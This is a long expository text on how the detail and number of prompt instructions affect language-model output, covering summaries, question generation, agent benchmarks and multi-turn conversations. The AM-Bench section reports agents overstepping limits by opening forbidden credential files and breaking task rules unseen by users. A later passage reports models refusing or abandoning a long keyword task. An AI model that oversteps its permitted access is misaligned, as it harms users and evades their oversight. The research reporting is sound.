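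Filling a gap in a story is also more constrained than writing a whole story, because the surrounding text limits what can have happened. In *Evaluating Whether LLMs Can Reliably Connect the DOTs?*, Hossain, Salvador and Karmaker (2026) created 9,142 gaps by removing one to three sentences at a time from news reports, encyclopedia articles and short stories. They asked 20 open models to fill the gaps, using prompts with different amounts of detail. The least detailed prompt contained only the text with the gap. The next added a one-line instruction to fill it, and a moderately detailed prompt explained the task in a paragraph.

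The average score on five automatic measures rose from 0.298 with the barest prompt to 0.348 with the paragraph, a gain of 16.7%. The one-line instruction accounted for nearly all of that gain, raising the score to 0.345. Ratings by GPT-4.1-mini on a five-point scale rose from 3.70 with the barest prompt to 3.76 with the one-line instruction and 3.80 with the paragraph. Once the prompt stated the task, further explanation added about 1% on either measure.

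However, the longer prompts in this experiment described the task in general and gave no information about the missing sentences themselves, such as who appears in them. The small gains therefore don't show that such information would be useless. The results fit the idea that the models relied heavily on the surrounding text. Hossain and colleagues also found that the models did worse on short texts and on gaps at the beginning or end, where there is less context, which fits the same idea.

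### Summaries: choosing the content

A summary has to leave out most of its source, and a bare request to summarize doesn't specify which parts. A 17-sentence article contains 680 sets of three sentences. Most would make poor summaries, but many would be accurate and readable, so accuracy alone isn't enough to choose between them. A reader can shorten a summary that is too long, but has to go back to the article for a fact the model left out.

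People face the same problem. In *Neural Text Summarization*, Kryściński, Keskar and colleagues (2019) asked people to summarize 100 news articles and highlight the sentences they had drawn on. One group covered whatever they considered most important. The other group's summaries had to answer three questions that other people had written about the article. The articles averaged 16.6 sentences, and the table shows how many sentences per article the participants agreed on.

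| People who chose the sentence | Without questions | With questions |
|---|---|---|
| All five | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| At least four | 0.21 | 0.71 |
| At least three | 0.63 | 1.39 |
| At least two | 1.70 | 2.40 |
| At least one | 5.41 | 4.52 |

Without questions, all five people agreed on only about three sentences across all 100 articles. A majority agreed on 0.63 sentences per article, compared with about 0.13 if each person had picked their roughly 1.6 sentences per article at random. With the questions, majority agreement more than doubled, although each person highlighted only slightly more sentences.

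One of the articles was about an auction at which nobody bought the glowing letters from the old Yankee Stadium. Two people had to say when the auction took place, who owned the letters and when the letters went up, and they wrote nearly interchangeable summaries. Of two people who were given no questions, one mentioned that the venue was also auctioning Mets memorabilia, and the other wrote about the owner's hopes of passing the letters on to a younger generation. The questions were bound to increase agreement to some extent, since people who answer the same question tend to highlight the sentence that contains the answer. An added instruction about content works the same way.

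Language models are far more consistent than these participants, but their choices don't match people's well. *Neural Text Summarization* predates instruction-tuned models. *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* (2025) examined what 13 such models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, treat as important. The models summarized medical abstracts and sections of scientific papers in 10, 20, 50, 100 and 200 words, and those that accept long inputs did the same with meeting transcripts. Information that stayed in even the shortest summaries counted as the most important to the model.

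When a model repeated the exercise, its ranking of topics hardly changed, with correlations of at least 0.96 between runs. Agreement on individual facts was lower, at roughly 0.75 to 0.80 on a scale where 1 is perfect. But the models' rankings had an average correlation of only 0.24 with those of 18 experts in the four fields, barely above the random baseline of 0.22.

Part of the mismatch arose because the experts disagreed with each other. Their ratings correlated at 0.60 for meetings and 0.46 for medical trials, but only 0.16 for astrophysics papers. But the models matched the experts only weakly even in the fields where the experts largely agreed. All three physicians rated the importance of statistically significant results 5 out of 5, while the models' summaries implied a rating of about 2.5.

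These results come closest to showing in prose the semantic collapse that Richter and Papadakis found in code. A physician who regenerates a summary of a trial will probably get much the same topics each time, and the summary may omit the statistics each time. Asking the model to rate the importance of topics is not a reliable way to discover this default, because the models' ratings correlated at only 0.33 with what they put in their summaries. It is safer for the physician to ask for the statistics.

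### How well models follow instructions about summaries

Instructions can steer the topic of a summary even in small models. Braun, Mucsányi and Bahrainian (2025), in *Logit Reweighting for Topic-Focused Summarization*, used news articles that each came with two human-written summaries on different topics. They prompted Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B to focus on one topic, described by a list of 25 related words. Scores for the requested topic roughly doubled, and scores for the other topic fell.

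The summaries also became less similar to the human-written ones. Braun and colleagues attribute this to the models repeating the instruction, including its topic words, at the start of the summary. The topic scores count those words, so the repetition may explain some of the apparent gain in focus. But when the researchers made topic words more likely only where they were already plausible, the models stayed on topic without a meaningful drop in quality. A current model may well avoid the problem with an ordinary prompt, though the researchers tested no model larger than 8 billion parameters.

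More recent results also suggest that models can change emphasis when asked. In *Learning to Control Summaries with Score Ranking* (2026), three commercial models shifted in the right direction when asked to favour either completeness or conciseness, although their overall scores were lower.

Models follow numerical limits less closely. In *Plan-and-Write* (2025), Mistral Large missed the requested length by an average of 33% to 40%, depending on the prompt. In *Zero-Shot Strategies for Length-Controllable Summarization* (2025), Llama 3 matched the requested length less accurately when the summary was longer, and its accuracy also depended on the unit in which the prompt gave the length. The length of the source text made little difference.

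Some instructions apply only to certain kinds of source. For a meeting, a user can ask for a summary of what one speaker said. *Exploring Iterative Controllable Summarization with Large Language Models* (2024) treats the choice of speaker as one of four things to control, along with topic, length and how much wording to copy from the source. *Adaptive Planning for Multi-Attribute Controllable Summarization with Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2025) combines these four and the amount of specific detail in one prompt. If the summary misses a requirement, a follow-up prompt restates it and asks for another attempt. The secretary of the governors could do the same by hand, first asking for a summary of what the head teacher said and then correcting the length.

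Telling the model who the reader is should also help, most of all when that reader differs from the one it writes for by default. Malaviya and colleagues found that default answers suited people with a basic knowledge of the topic better than experts, so experts have more to gain from stating their expertise.

### Question generation: focus and difficulty

A summary can cover several points, but a question is usually about one. In one fable, a hare challenges a turtle to a race, falls asleep and loses. A teacher could ask who issued the challenge, what the hare did after leaving the turtle behind, or what happened because the turtle kept going. All three are good questions, and they fit a request for "a question about this story" equally well.

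In Niwa and Iso's figures, theme sentences survived in 48% of the question-generation examples and 35% of the summarization examples, while keywords survived in 36% and 51%, respectively. This may be because a theme can narrow a question down almost completely, but a summary with the right theme still has to include the right details. Planning sentences survived three times as often for summaries, since a single question has little structure to plan.

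Leite and Lopes Cardoso (2025), in *Advancing Question Generation with Joint Narrative and Difficulty Control*, measured the effect of telling a model which type of question to write. They used FairytaleQA, a set of 10,580 questions and answers that education experts wrote about 278 stories and sorted into seven types. They trained one version of Flan-T5, a model with under a billion parameters, to write questions from the story alone, and another to write them from the story and the question type. They compared the output with the experts' questions using ROUGE-L.

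| Type of question | Story only | Story and type | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting | 0.269 | 0.537 | 26.8 |
| Feeling | 0.281 | 0.527 | 24.6 |
| Outcome | 0.227 | 0.458 | 23.1 |
| Cause | 0.271 | 0.412 | 14.1 |
| Action | 0.287 | 0.427 | 14.0 |
| Prediction | 0.251 | 0.348 | 9.7 |
| Character | 0.227 | 0.304 | 7.7 |

These gains are large for a label of one or two words. A teacher could realistically supply the label before seeing any question, so it reveals less about the reference text than a list of keywords would.

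But some of the gain may come from the form of the questions. Questions about feelings often begin with "How did" and end with "feel", so two of them share words even if they concern different characters and events. Leite and Lopes Cardoso give an example of successful control in which the expert asked "What did Matte and Maie do on Saturdays?" and the model generated "What did Maie and Matte do to provide for themselves?" The ROUGE-L score is 0.44, but a child might answer one question and not the other. A label such as "setting" gets the model to generate the right kind of question without specifying which fact the teacher wants to test.

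Difficulty is harder to specify. Leite and Lopes Cardoso define it with the Rasch model, a standard formula from educational testing. The probability that a learner with ability θ answers a question of difficulty b correctly is

P(correct) = e^(θ − b) / (1 + e^(θ − b)).

If ability and difficulty are equal, the learner has a 50% chance of answering correctly. If the question is one unit harder, the chance falls to 27%. To estimate difficulty (b) without recruiting children, the researchers had five question-answering programs of varying quality attempt the experts' questions. They then trained the question writer on labels ranging from "easy" to "extreme".

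When the prompt specified only the difficulty, all five programs answered fewer questions correctly as the requested level rose. When it also specified the type of question, the easy, hard and extreme levels remained distinct, but the middle ones became hard to tell apart. The two requirements can conflict. For example, a question about a character is often a simple "who" question, which is hard to make more difficult. Merging the three middle levels into one made control over difficulty more reliable.

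Some questions also counted as difficult because they were flawed, which lowered the success rate. The researchers read 100 generated question-answer pairs and found that 14 contained invented details and 10 made no sense. One question asked who had appeared "to the hunter at the swan", but the passage mentioned neither a hunter nor a swan.

Prompting alone did worse in *Difficulty-Controllable Multiple-Choice Question Generation Using Large Language Models and Direct Preference Optimization* (2025). The prompts contained 3, 10 or 30 example questions at three levels of difficulty, but the actual difficulty of the new questions did not correlate with the level requested. Models the researchers trained on questions labelled by difficulty did produce harder questions on request.

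An added instruction can be clear and still fail. To write a harder question, a model has to predict which questions learners will get wrong, and a difficulty rating gives it no method for doing that. A teacher could instead ask for something the model can check against the passage, such as a question whose answer requires combining two sentences.

### Vague questions about pictures

When people ask about a picture, some of the information missing from their question is in the picture, whereas in the tasks so far much of it was in the user's head. Choi, Son and colleagues (2026) collected 653 such questions from Korean online communities for *What Users Leave Unsaid*. One person posted a picture of a ceiling fitting and asked "How do I remove this?" Another posted a scene from a video game and asked whether there were more "besides those 3 baby dragons".

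The researchers then had GPT-5.1 rewrite each question to make its meaning explicit, and three people checked the rewrites. The question about dragons became one about the game Genshin Impact and a quest from a particular character. The models received the picture with both versions. GPT-5-Mini scored the answers against a checklist of one to five points per question.

Rewriting the questions raised the scores of all six models in this comparison by 8 to 22 points. GPT-5 rose from 48.0% to 57.6%, Gemini 2.5 Pro from 48.5% to 56.7%, and GPT-5-Nano, the smallest OpenAI model tested, from 21.2% to 43.0%. Giving GPT-5 web search without rewriting the question added 7.6 points, less than the 9.6 points from rewriting alone. A model that can't identify the game will have trouble searching for the quest.

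Clarification accounts for only part of these gains. GPT-5.1 was told to put information from the picture into the question, and it could use web search to check the names of games and products. The rewritten question about dragons therefore gave the tested model some information that it would otherwise have had to recognize in the picture. This would help explain why the weakest model gained the most. In terms of the formula, the original input often settled what the user meant, but the model failed to work it out.

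How much a real user could add depends on the question. The person who asked about the dragons presumably knew which game they were playing and could have said so. Someone who photographs a worm-like creature off Jeju Island and asks what it is can't supply its name, because the name is what they want to know. Another question asks where to buy a strip of wood that a dog had torn off. The checklist gives credit for identifying the strip as a wooden skirting board, so a rewrite that used that term would give away part of the answer.

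Choi and colleagues also removed the questions that were easy for GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Claude 3.5. This step discarded 87.6% of the remaining questions, presumably including many vague ones that models could already handle. The gain of 8 to 22 points therefore applies to hard questions, and the average gain across all the questions people ask about pictures could be much smaller.

### Agents: goals, context and constraints

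An agent receives files and software tools as well as a request, so it often has more information than a model that only writes text. It can also fail in more ways, because it can produce the right result by forbidden means. *AM-Bench* assesses completion and compliance separately. A run is complete if the agent produces the required result through the required steps, compliant if the agent breaks none of the task's rules, and successful only if it is both.

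Huang and colleagues ran all seven versions of their 48 tasks with five models, including GPT-5.6-Sol and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. They combined each model with four harnesses, the software that passes information to a model and carries out its actions. The table shows the average percentages. The last column is an estimate of what the success rate would have been if someone had answered the agents' questions.

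| Version of the task | Complete | Compliant | Success | Success with questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully specified | 77.0 | 98.7 | 76.5 | – |
| Ambiguous goal | 25.9 | 94.3 | 25.0 | 31.6 |
| Missing goal | 13.8 | 92.5 | 12.5 | 36.6 |
| Ambiguous context | 30.4 | 91.7 | 27.8 | 34.4 |
| Missing context | 21.0 | 91.9 | 19.4 | 29.1 |
| Ambiguous constraints | 72.3 | 46.6 | 33.7 | 36.8 |
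| Missing constraints | 77.5 | 4.7 | 0.0 | 3.2 |

When the goal was missing, 80% of runs broke no rules but did not complete the task. In some of these, the agent sensibly stopped to ask what the user wanted, but nobody replied.

Having access to the missing information isn't enough if an agent can't tell it apart from the alternatives. When the context was ambiguous, the agents knew what to produce but had to work out which sources to use. In one task, the full version told the agent to prepare a sales report from a specific authoritative source, while the ambiguous version mentioned only "available task sources". The right source was still available, and one of the tools had "primary data" in its name. Even so, ambiguous context lowered success to 27.8% on average across the tasks and increased the amount of text the models processed by 69%.

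Each underspecified version lowered the success rate on at least 45 of the 48 tasks, but the size of the drop varied widely. With ambiguous constraints, the success rate fell by between 22 and 72 percentage points on the middle half of the tasks and rose on two tasks.

Success on clear requests did not reliably predict success on unclear ones. GPT-5.6-Sol and GPT-5.6-Luna had the two highest success rates of the five models on fully specified tasks, but the two lowest averages across the other six versions, at 17.0% and 13.6%. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had the highest average, at 24.8%.

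### Why no run succeeded with missing constraints

The table shows zero for runs with missing constraints because Huang and colleagues still scored them against those constraints, which the agents had not seen. The agents otherwise completed 77.5% of the tasks, about as many as with full instructions.

The changes to the tasks went further than leaving out a rule. In one task, the agent has to find three times for a meeting and draft an invitation. The full version forbids opening protected profiles or "validation packets", and the description of the relevant tool warns that it exposes credentials and isn't needed. The version with missing constraints drops the rule and the warning. It also adds an instruction to "use any readiness or validation material that appears useful", and the tool's new description offers "the complete validation packet for this task". An agent that uses the tool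 therefore fails for following its instructions.

Huang and colleagues' guidelines for writing these versions allowed but did not require such encouragement, so it may not appear in all 48 tasks. The zero therefore reflects up to three changes: a missing rule, a missing warning and sometimes an invitation to break the rule. It doesn't show how often an agent would break an unstated rule without encouragement. Measuring that would require a version that omits both the rule and the invitation.

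The experiment does show that a user can't detect this kind of failure from the result. The meeting times and invitation could be what the user wanted, even if the agent's log shows that it opened confidential files during the task. Agents also often broke the rules when some restriction remained. With ambiguous constraints, 38.6% of runs completed the task but violated a rule.

### What answers to the agents' questions could recover

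To estimate the value of clarification, Huang and colleagues took each run in which an agent had asked a question and replaced its result with the average for the fully specified version. If C is 1 for a run with a question and 0 otherwise, J is 1 for a successful run and 0 otherwise, and F is the success rate of the same model and harness on the full version of that task, the estimate for a run is

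(1 − C) × J + C × F.

Answers would help most when the goal is missing, raising success from 12.5% to 36.6%, compared with 31.6% for ambiguous goals. An agent with a vague goal can pick an interpretation and continue, so it has a less obvious reason to ask than an agent with no goal.

For missing constraints, success would rise only to 3.2%. Every run with missing constraints failed, so J is always 0 and the estimate is the average of C × F. If F was near its overall average of 76.5%, agents asked a question in about 4% of these runs. By the same reasoning, they asked one in at least 30% of the runs with missing goals.

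The harness, or software around the model, also affected how often agents asked questions. Averaged over the six underspecified versions, agents asked in 26.6% of runs with the NullClaw harness and in 8.5% to 10.7% with the other three. NullClaw's success rate was 2.3 points below that of Codex, the best harness, but would have been 6.4 points above it if questions had been answered. An agent that asks can therefore score below one that guesses when a benchmark leaves questions unanswered.

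The estimates assume that one question restores everything missing from the request, including things the agent didn't ask about. They also leave out any rule the agent broke before it asked. Both assumptions are generous, particularly for constraints, because an agent may open a forbidden file before asking about the format of the report.

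## When do more instructions make the output worse?

A model is less likely to meet a requirement that the prompt leaves out, but stating many requirements together can make it less likely to meet each one. Yang and colleagues tested prompts that stated 1, 5, 10 or 19 of the 20 requirements they had collected for each task. When a requirement was the only one in the prompt, the models met it 98.7% of the time on average. When 19 appeared together, the average fell to 85.0% for GPT-4o and 79.7% for Llama-3.3-70B.

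If failures were independent, a model that met each requirement 98.7% of the time would meet all 19 in 0.987^19, or 78%, of its outputs. At 85.0%, it would meet all 19 in 0.85^19, or less than 5%. But GPT-4o met about 16 of the 19 requirements in a typical output, so the longest prompts did not necessarily produce the worst results. Adding a requirement makes the output worse only if it reduces how well the output meets the other requirements by more than it improves how well the output meets the new one.

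### Conflict and neglect

Models follow some requirements less often because they conflict with others. Yang and colleagues compared how often models met each requirement with and without each of the others in the prompt. In 11.4% of pairs, stating one lowered compliance with the other by more than 5%. Compliance fell by up to 41.1% when the prompt asked for code to be explained to a beginner and also for its dependencies or error handling to be covered. For product descriptions, a ban on Markdown, the symbols that produce headings and bullet points, conflicted with a request for text that was easy to skim.

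Models also failed to meet requirements that did not obviously conflict with any others. With 19 requirements in the prompt, Llama's compliance with a request to mention transport availability fell by 63.9%, and GPT-4o's compliance with a request for analogies and examples fell by 81.3%. Yang and colleagues attribute these failures to the models' limited ability to follow many instructions. But nearly all of the long prompts for code explanations also set a 500-word limit, which analogies had to fit within alongside everything else, so some of the failures may reflect a conflict over length.

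One formatting instruction can make several others impossible to follow. Anand and Chattaraj (2026), in *Instruction Stacking Collapse*, gave GPT-5-mini eight instructions at once, including one to write valid JSON, a strict data format. The model wrote valid JSON, but its answer failed four of the other seven instructions. It had no separate summary line, short title or Markdown heading, and it wasn't all in lower case.

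Anand and Chattaraj drew up to 20 instructions at random from a pool of 22 and tested three models. With one instruction, the models complied about 96% of the time. With 20, the rate fell to 60% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 43% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 20% for GPT-5-mini. No model could have reached 100%, because 15 of the 231 pairs of instructions are logically impossible to satisfy together, such as a maximum of 50 words and a minimum of 150. A random set of 20 instructions contains about 12 of those pairs on average. Of the pairs that a model could satisfy, about 12% failed more often than the results for each instruction alone would predict.

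*Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) tested whether a model neglects instructions even when they don't conflict. Each rule replaced one word with another in a meaningless text. The rules couldn't contradict each other, and a program could check every replacement. GPT-4o mini could handle about 37 rules before the share of correct replacements fell below 95%. A long list can therefore cause errors even without conflict, though GPT-4o mini is an old and small model.

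### From 500 keywords to 5,000

*How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues, 2025) introduced IFScale, a test that also uses simple, similar instructions. A model has to write a business report that includes every item on a list of words such as "accountability". The words come from annual reports that companies filed with the US financial regulator. The researchers tested 20 models on lists of 10 to 500 words, five times at each length, and a program counted how many of the listed words appeared.

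Some models' accuracy stayed nearly perfect up to a threshold and then dropped, some models' declined steadily, and others' fell quickly before levelling off at a low score. The table gives examples of each pattern, with the percentage of words each model included.

| Model | Decline | 10 words | 100 words | 250 words | 500 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, high reasoning effort | Threshold | 100 | 98.2 | 97.8 | 62.8 |
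| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Threshold | 100 | 98.4 | 84.8 | 68.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | Steady | 98.0 | 95.4 | 74.0 | 48.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Early | 98.0 | 43.4 | 16.6 | 8.5 |

When given lists of 150 to 200 words to include, models were more likely to miss words near the end. GPT-4.1-mini's error rate on a 100-word list was more than three times as high in the last third as in the first. With very long lists, the errors spread more evenly, so putting the most important instructions first helps less. Models sometimes wrote a variant, such as "accountable" for "accountability", but on long lists they mostly left words out.

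Newer models can handle far more instructions before they start to miss some. In May 2026, Arize, a company that sells software for monitoring AI systems, reran the test and reported the results in *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions*. The new models reached 100% on the original 500 words, so Arize built a vocabulary of 10,000. DeepSeek V4 Pro began to drop words at about 750 and missed nearly half of a list of 2,000. Claude Opus 4.7 missed about half at 5,000. GPT-5.5 dipped at 4,000 but included 99% at 5,000, and Gemini 3.1 Pro also did very well up to 5,000.

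Beyond their limits, some models failed in new ways. Gemini used up its output allowance on reasoning and wrote little or no report. GPT-5.5 sometimes stopped partway and wrote that the request was impractical. Claude often refused to start, apparently because combinations of words in the list triggered a safety filter, and Arize had to remove words that might seem dangerous.

### Why seven requirements can be harder than 5,000

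GPT-5.5 did much worse in a test with far fewer instructions. Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, gave 15 models between 1 and 12 requirements of mixed kinds, such as a fixed number of paragraphs, a banned letter or a limit on word length, and used a program to check each requirement. The best model, GPT-5.5, met every requirement in fewer than half of its outputs once there were seven. Claude Opus 4.7 fell below half at six, and 12 of the 15 models did so at three or fewer.

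Part of the difference comes from the scoring. An output with 99% of 5,000 required words is missing 50, so it would fail a test that requires all of them. Vasileva found that failures were nearly independent, so a model that meets each of seven requirements 90% of the time would meet all seven only about 48% of the time (0.9^7). Requiring every instruction to be met matters when one mistake makes an output unusable, for example when another program has to read it.

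The requirements were also harder to meet. A keyword requirement is met once the model writes the word, but a single extra sentence can break a rule about the number of sentences. In Vasileva's test, compliance with requirements about structure fell twice as fast as compliance with those about vocabulary as requirements were added, and models continued to include required words reliably. Having a model plan before writing made no difference. Having it correct its work, or keeping the best of five attempts, let it handle only one or two more requirements.

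The current limit depends on the kind of instructions and on how many mistakes the user can accept. The strongest models of early 2026 could include thousands of required keywords, but could not reliably meet more than five or six requirements of different kinds at once. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) tested the range between these extremes by asking five models to write a short essay under 10 to 160 rules. By 80 rules, essentially no essay met all of them, however the list was formatted and wherever it appeared in the prompt.

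### Why a few additions did no harm

Niwa and Iso found no such decline. Their added sentences slightly raised instruction-following ratings, from 4.12 to 4.43 out of 5 for GPT-3.5. But those additions averaged only 49 words and covered at most six points, whereas Yang and colleagues' longest prompts stated 19 requirements.

The additions were also unusually compatible. For each example, they all described the same reference text, so at least one text came close to satisfying all of them. Requirements that a user collects from several colleagues may conflict. Niwa and Iso's filters had also removed confusing or unhelpful sentences.

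The rating scale may have hidden some failures too. An output that misses one requirement can still earn a 4, and language models can be generous judges. Kutomanov describes an experiment by Harada and colleagues in which models received ten instructions at once. According to a judge model, 65.7% of answers met all ten, but a program found that only 21.3% did. Niwa and Iso's result is good evidence that a few compatible additions are safe, but it provides little evidence about long lists.

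### Needless and wrong additions

A single unnecessary instruction can also make the output worse. *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving* (2026) took tasks that models had solved and added constraints that their successful answers already met. For instance, if a correct answer had three paragraphs, the added constraint might ask for three paragraphs. Task performance still fell significantly across many kinds of constraint.

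Format rules can also make the output worse. *Did You Forget What I Asked?* (2026) combined such rules with a second task. According to Kutomanov's survey, compliance with the rules fell by 2% to 21%, and one model's accuracy on school-level arithmetic problems fell from 93% to 27%. Repeating the rule at the end of the prompt often restored compliance to between 90% and 100%. Extra words can therefore help when they draw attention to an existing requirement, but better compliance doesn't guarantee better arithmetic.

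A needless ban may even suggest the thing it forbids. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) tested instructions such as not to say "Paris" and found that the ban made the forbidden word more probable in 27.2% of failures, so most failures must have had another cause. The ban also made the word more probable in 12.8% of successes, so a rise in probability often did no harm.

An instruction that is wrong for the task can do more damage, because the model may follow it. Suppose the school secretary reuses an old prompt that ends "Make it suitable for the newsletter", although she now wants the decisions from the governors' meeting. The original weights were 0.6 for an overview, 0.3 for the decisions and 0.1 for a notice for parents. If someone who wants the notice has a 90% chance of adding this sentence, and anyone else a 1% chance, the notice gets a new weight of

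(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.6 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.9) = 0.09 / 0.099 = 0.91.

An added instruction can make the model default to the least likely reading of the request. More specific instructions can help more when they are right, but they can also mislead more when they are wrong.

*AM-Bench* included a wrong instruction of this kind, a sentence inviting agents to use forbidden validation material. The task also left out the rule against using it, so we can't tell how much that sentence alone contributed to the failures.

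Irrelevant keywords can likewise bring in irrelevant content. When Jaroslawicz and colleagues asked Grok 3 to include 500 keywords in a report, it wrote about a fictional technology company with a battery "gigafactory", a promissory note and agreements filed in Delaware. This was harmless because the company was fictional, but in a summary of a real meeting, an irrelevant keyword could lead a model to add a topic that nobody discussed.

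### Instructions applied too broadly

An instruction that suits the situation the user had in mind can cause problems in others. Someone who asks for short answers usually wants fewer words, but would still expect to hear about a serious risk. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) tested what happens when an assistant stores a preference for brevity and applies it to later questions. The table shows the percentage of answers that left out information critical to a decision.

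| Model | Stored preference | With a one-line instruction | With a two-stage answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 68 | 58 | 44 |
| DeepSeek | 47 | 31 | 19 |
| GLM | 37 | 26 | 16 |
| Luna | 26 | 26 | 17 |
| Haiku | 23 | 13 | 10 |

The two-stage method separates deciding what the answer must contain from deciding how to phrase it. It restored more information than the one-line instruction, but every model still left out more than it did in a neutral condition, by 7 to 28 percentage points. The main effect of the one-line instruction was to add warnings that something was missing. Omissions without a warning fell from 18–54% to 2–8%. Without a warning, a short answer can seem complete, so the user has no reason to ask for the rest.

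A model can also give a detail more importance than the user intended. In Akli and colleagues' tests, for example, a stated limit on input size led Claude Sonnet 4 to use a faulty method.

Users can reduce both risks by stating when an instruction applies and what takes priority. *Bridging Auxiliary Constraints to Resolve Instruction Following in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) has a model write an extra instruction to reconcile two that seem to conflict. In its example, the extra instruction reconciles "be concise" with "provide detailed explanations" by asking for precise language that includes "all necessary details", but the model must still decide which details are necessary. "Keep it under 200 words, but never omit a deadline" would leave the model less to decide.

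### Choosing what to state

Models meet many requirements without being told, so a prompt doesn't have to state everything the user wants. Yang and colleagues treat the choice as an optimization problem. For n requirements, let r be a list of n zeros and ones, with 1 for each requirement that the prompt states and 0 for each that it omits. The aim is to find

r* = argmax f(r), for r in {0,1}^n,

where f(r) is the average rate at which outputs meet all n requirements, including the unstated ones. The "argmax" is the choice of r that gives the highest score.

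Suppose the secretary has four requirements for her summary. The table gives invented rates for three prompts, with an asterisk beside each requirement the prompt states. Four requirements would interfere with each other less than they do in this example.

| Requirement | State all four | Omit full sentences | Also omit deadlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| List the decisions | 90%* | 93%* | 95%* |
| Name who must act | 84%* | 90%* | 93%* |
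| Give each deadline | 80%* | 88%* | 30% |
| Use full sentences | 99%* | 98% | 98% |
| Average, f(r) | 88.25% | 92.25% | 79% |

The model nearly always writes in full sentences, even without being told to. Omitting that instruction makes the model meet the requirement 1 percentage point less often and the other three requirements 3, 6 and 8 points more often, so the average number of requirements met rises from 3.53 to 3.69. Omitting the instruction to include deadlines as well is a mistake, because the model rarely includes them by default. It then meets the deadline requirement 58 points less often and the others only slightly more often.

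With 20 requirements there are 2^20, or about a million, combinations, too many to test all of them. Yang and colleagues therefore used a search method called the Tree-structured Parzen Estimator. It tries some combinations, splits them into a high-scoring and a low-scoring group, and estimates which choices are more common in the high-scoring group. It then tries new combinations that resemble that group.

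Yang and colleagues applied the method to Llama-3.3-70B, starting from prompts with 19 requirements. Average compliance rose by 3.8 percentage points. They report that the prompts used 41% to 45% fewer tokens, though the averages in their results table imply a slightly larger reduction of 43% to 51%, depending on the task. The search omitted about 53% of requirements overall and 77% of format requirements, which models tend to meet by default.

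The improvement in compliance varied by task, from 8.7 points for product descriptions to 1.9 for code explanations and only 0.7 for travel advice. A second optimizer, which rewrote the prompt instead of only choosing what to include, raised compliance more, by 5.8 points on average. In one example, it reordered 19 requirements for explaining code and cut them to 14 by merging related ones and dropping others, and compliance rose from 75.4% to 86.7%.

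Both methods scored each trial prompt by checking the individual requirements. A version of the rewriting optimizer that used only an overall rating gave inconsistent results. Yang and colleagues then gave it the same dollar budget, which allowed 60 rounds instead of 9. On code explanations, it came within 0.2 points of the version with individual checks, but took 2.8 times as long. Specific feedback therefore made the search more efficient, but more attempts could largely replace it.

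Tidying a prompt may be enough to improve a weaker model's compliance. Anand and Chattaraj had Claude Sonnet 4.6 group related instructions, merge overlapping ones and add a note about which should take priority in a conflict. For prompts with 8 to 20 instructions, this raised compliance by 11.0 points for GPT-5-mini and 3.3 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but made no reliable difference for Sonnet.

Selecting which instructions to include helps only when the model's default behaviour already covers part of what the user wants. Vasileva tested arbitrary rules, such as avoiding a particular letter, that few outputs would satisfy by chance, so leaving one out almost guarantees that the output breaks it. This may be why Vasileva concludes that no selection or arrangement of constraints prevents the decline, which seems to contradict Yang and colleagues.

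The formula also weights all requirements equally. A travel prompt could score higher by neglecting visas in favour of two minor points about tone, which would leave the traveller worse off. Weighting requirements by importance would address this, but someone has to choose the weights. Omitting a requirement from the prompt is also risky if no one keeps checking it, because a new version of the model may no longer meet it by default. Yang and colleagues recommend continuing to check every requirement, stated or not.

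Prompts tend to grow over time. *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?* (2026) examines the files in which developers keep standing instructions for coding agents. As an instruction gets older, people forget why it is there and become less willing to delete it. If the chance of deletion falls geometrically with age, a fixed share of all instructions ever written is never deleted, so the file grows as long as people keep adding to it.

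Deleting instructions one at a time does not reliably show which ones are unnecessary. Suppose the secretary's prompt contains both "Give every deadline" and "End each action with its due date". Removing either one alone makes no difference, so both look redundant, but if she removes both, the deadlines disappear from the output. She would have to test the prompt without both to discover that she needs one of them.

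## Does it matter when the clarification arrives?

The school secretary could ask for deadlines in her first message or after reading the model's overview of the governors' meeting. Real models do much worse when the same information arrives piece by piece than when it arrives all at once. Under Bayes' rule, the timing would make no difference, because multiplying by the same likelihoods in a different order gives the same weights.

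For *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025), Laban, Hayashi and colleagues split each of about 600 instructions from existing tests into pieces. The first piece gives the general aim, and each later piece adds one detail. In one maths problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the model has to work out when he will have 60. The split version begins with "How long before Jay's ready for the snowball fight?" and the numbers come in later messages.

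GPT-4o-mini simulated the user. It revealed at most one piece of the instruction per message, choosing whichever best fitted the conversation so far. The model under test wasn't told that more details would follow. A conversation ended when the model gave a correct answer or the pieces ran out. Laban and colleagues tested 15 models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and ran each instruction ten times in each setting, for a total of more than 200,000 conversations.

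The table shows GPT-4.1's results on the six tasks. The scores for captions and summaries are marks out of 100, and the others are percentages of correct answers.

| Task | Original instruction | All pieces in one message | One piece at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a Python function | 96.6 | 88.7 | 72.6 |
| Write a database query | 93.0 | 86.5 | 46.0 |
| Write commands for software tools | 94.7 | 98.5 | 62.9 |
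| Solve a school maths problem | 91.7 | 89.7 | 70.7 |
| Write a caption for a table (data-to-text) | 54.6 | 54.4 | 28.6 |
| Summarize about 20 documents, with citations | 26.5 | 26.8 | 13.3 |

GPT-4.1 lost 38% of its original score on average, close to the 39% average across all the models. Every model did worse on every task.

### What the one-message control shows

Splitting an instruction into pieces also rewords it, which could lose some information. To check for this, Laban and colleagues gave the models all the pieces at once, as a list in a single message. The models kept 95.1% of their original score on average, so rewording can explain only about 5 of the 39 percentage points. The rest of the loss arises because the pieces come in separate messages, with the model replying in between.

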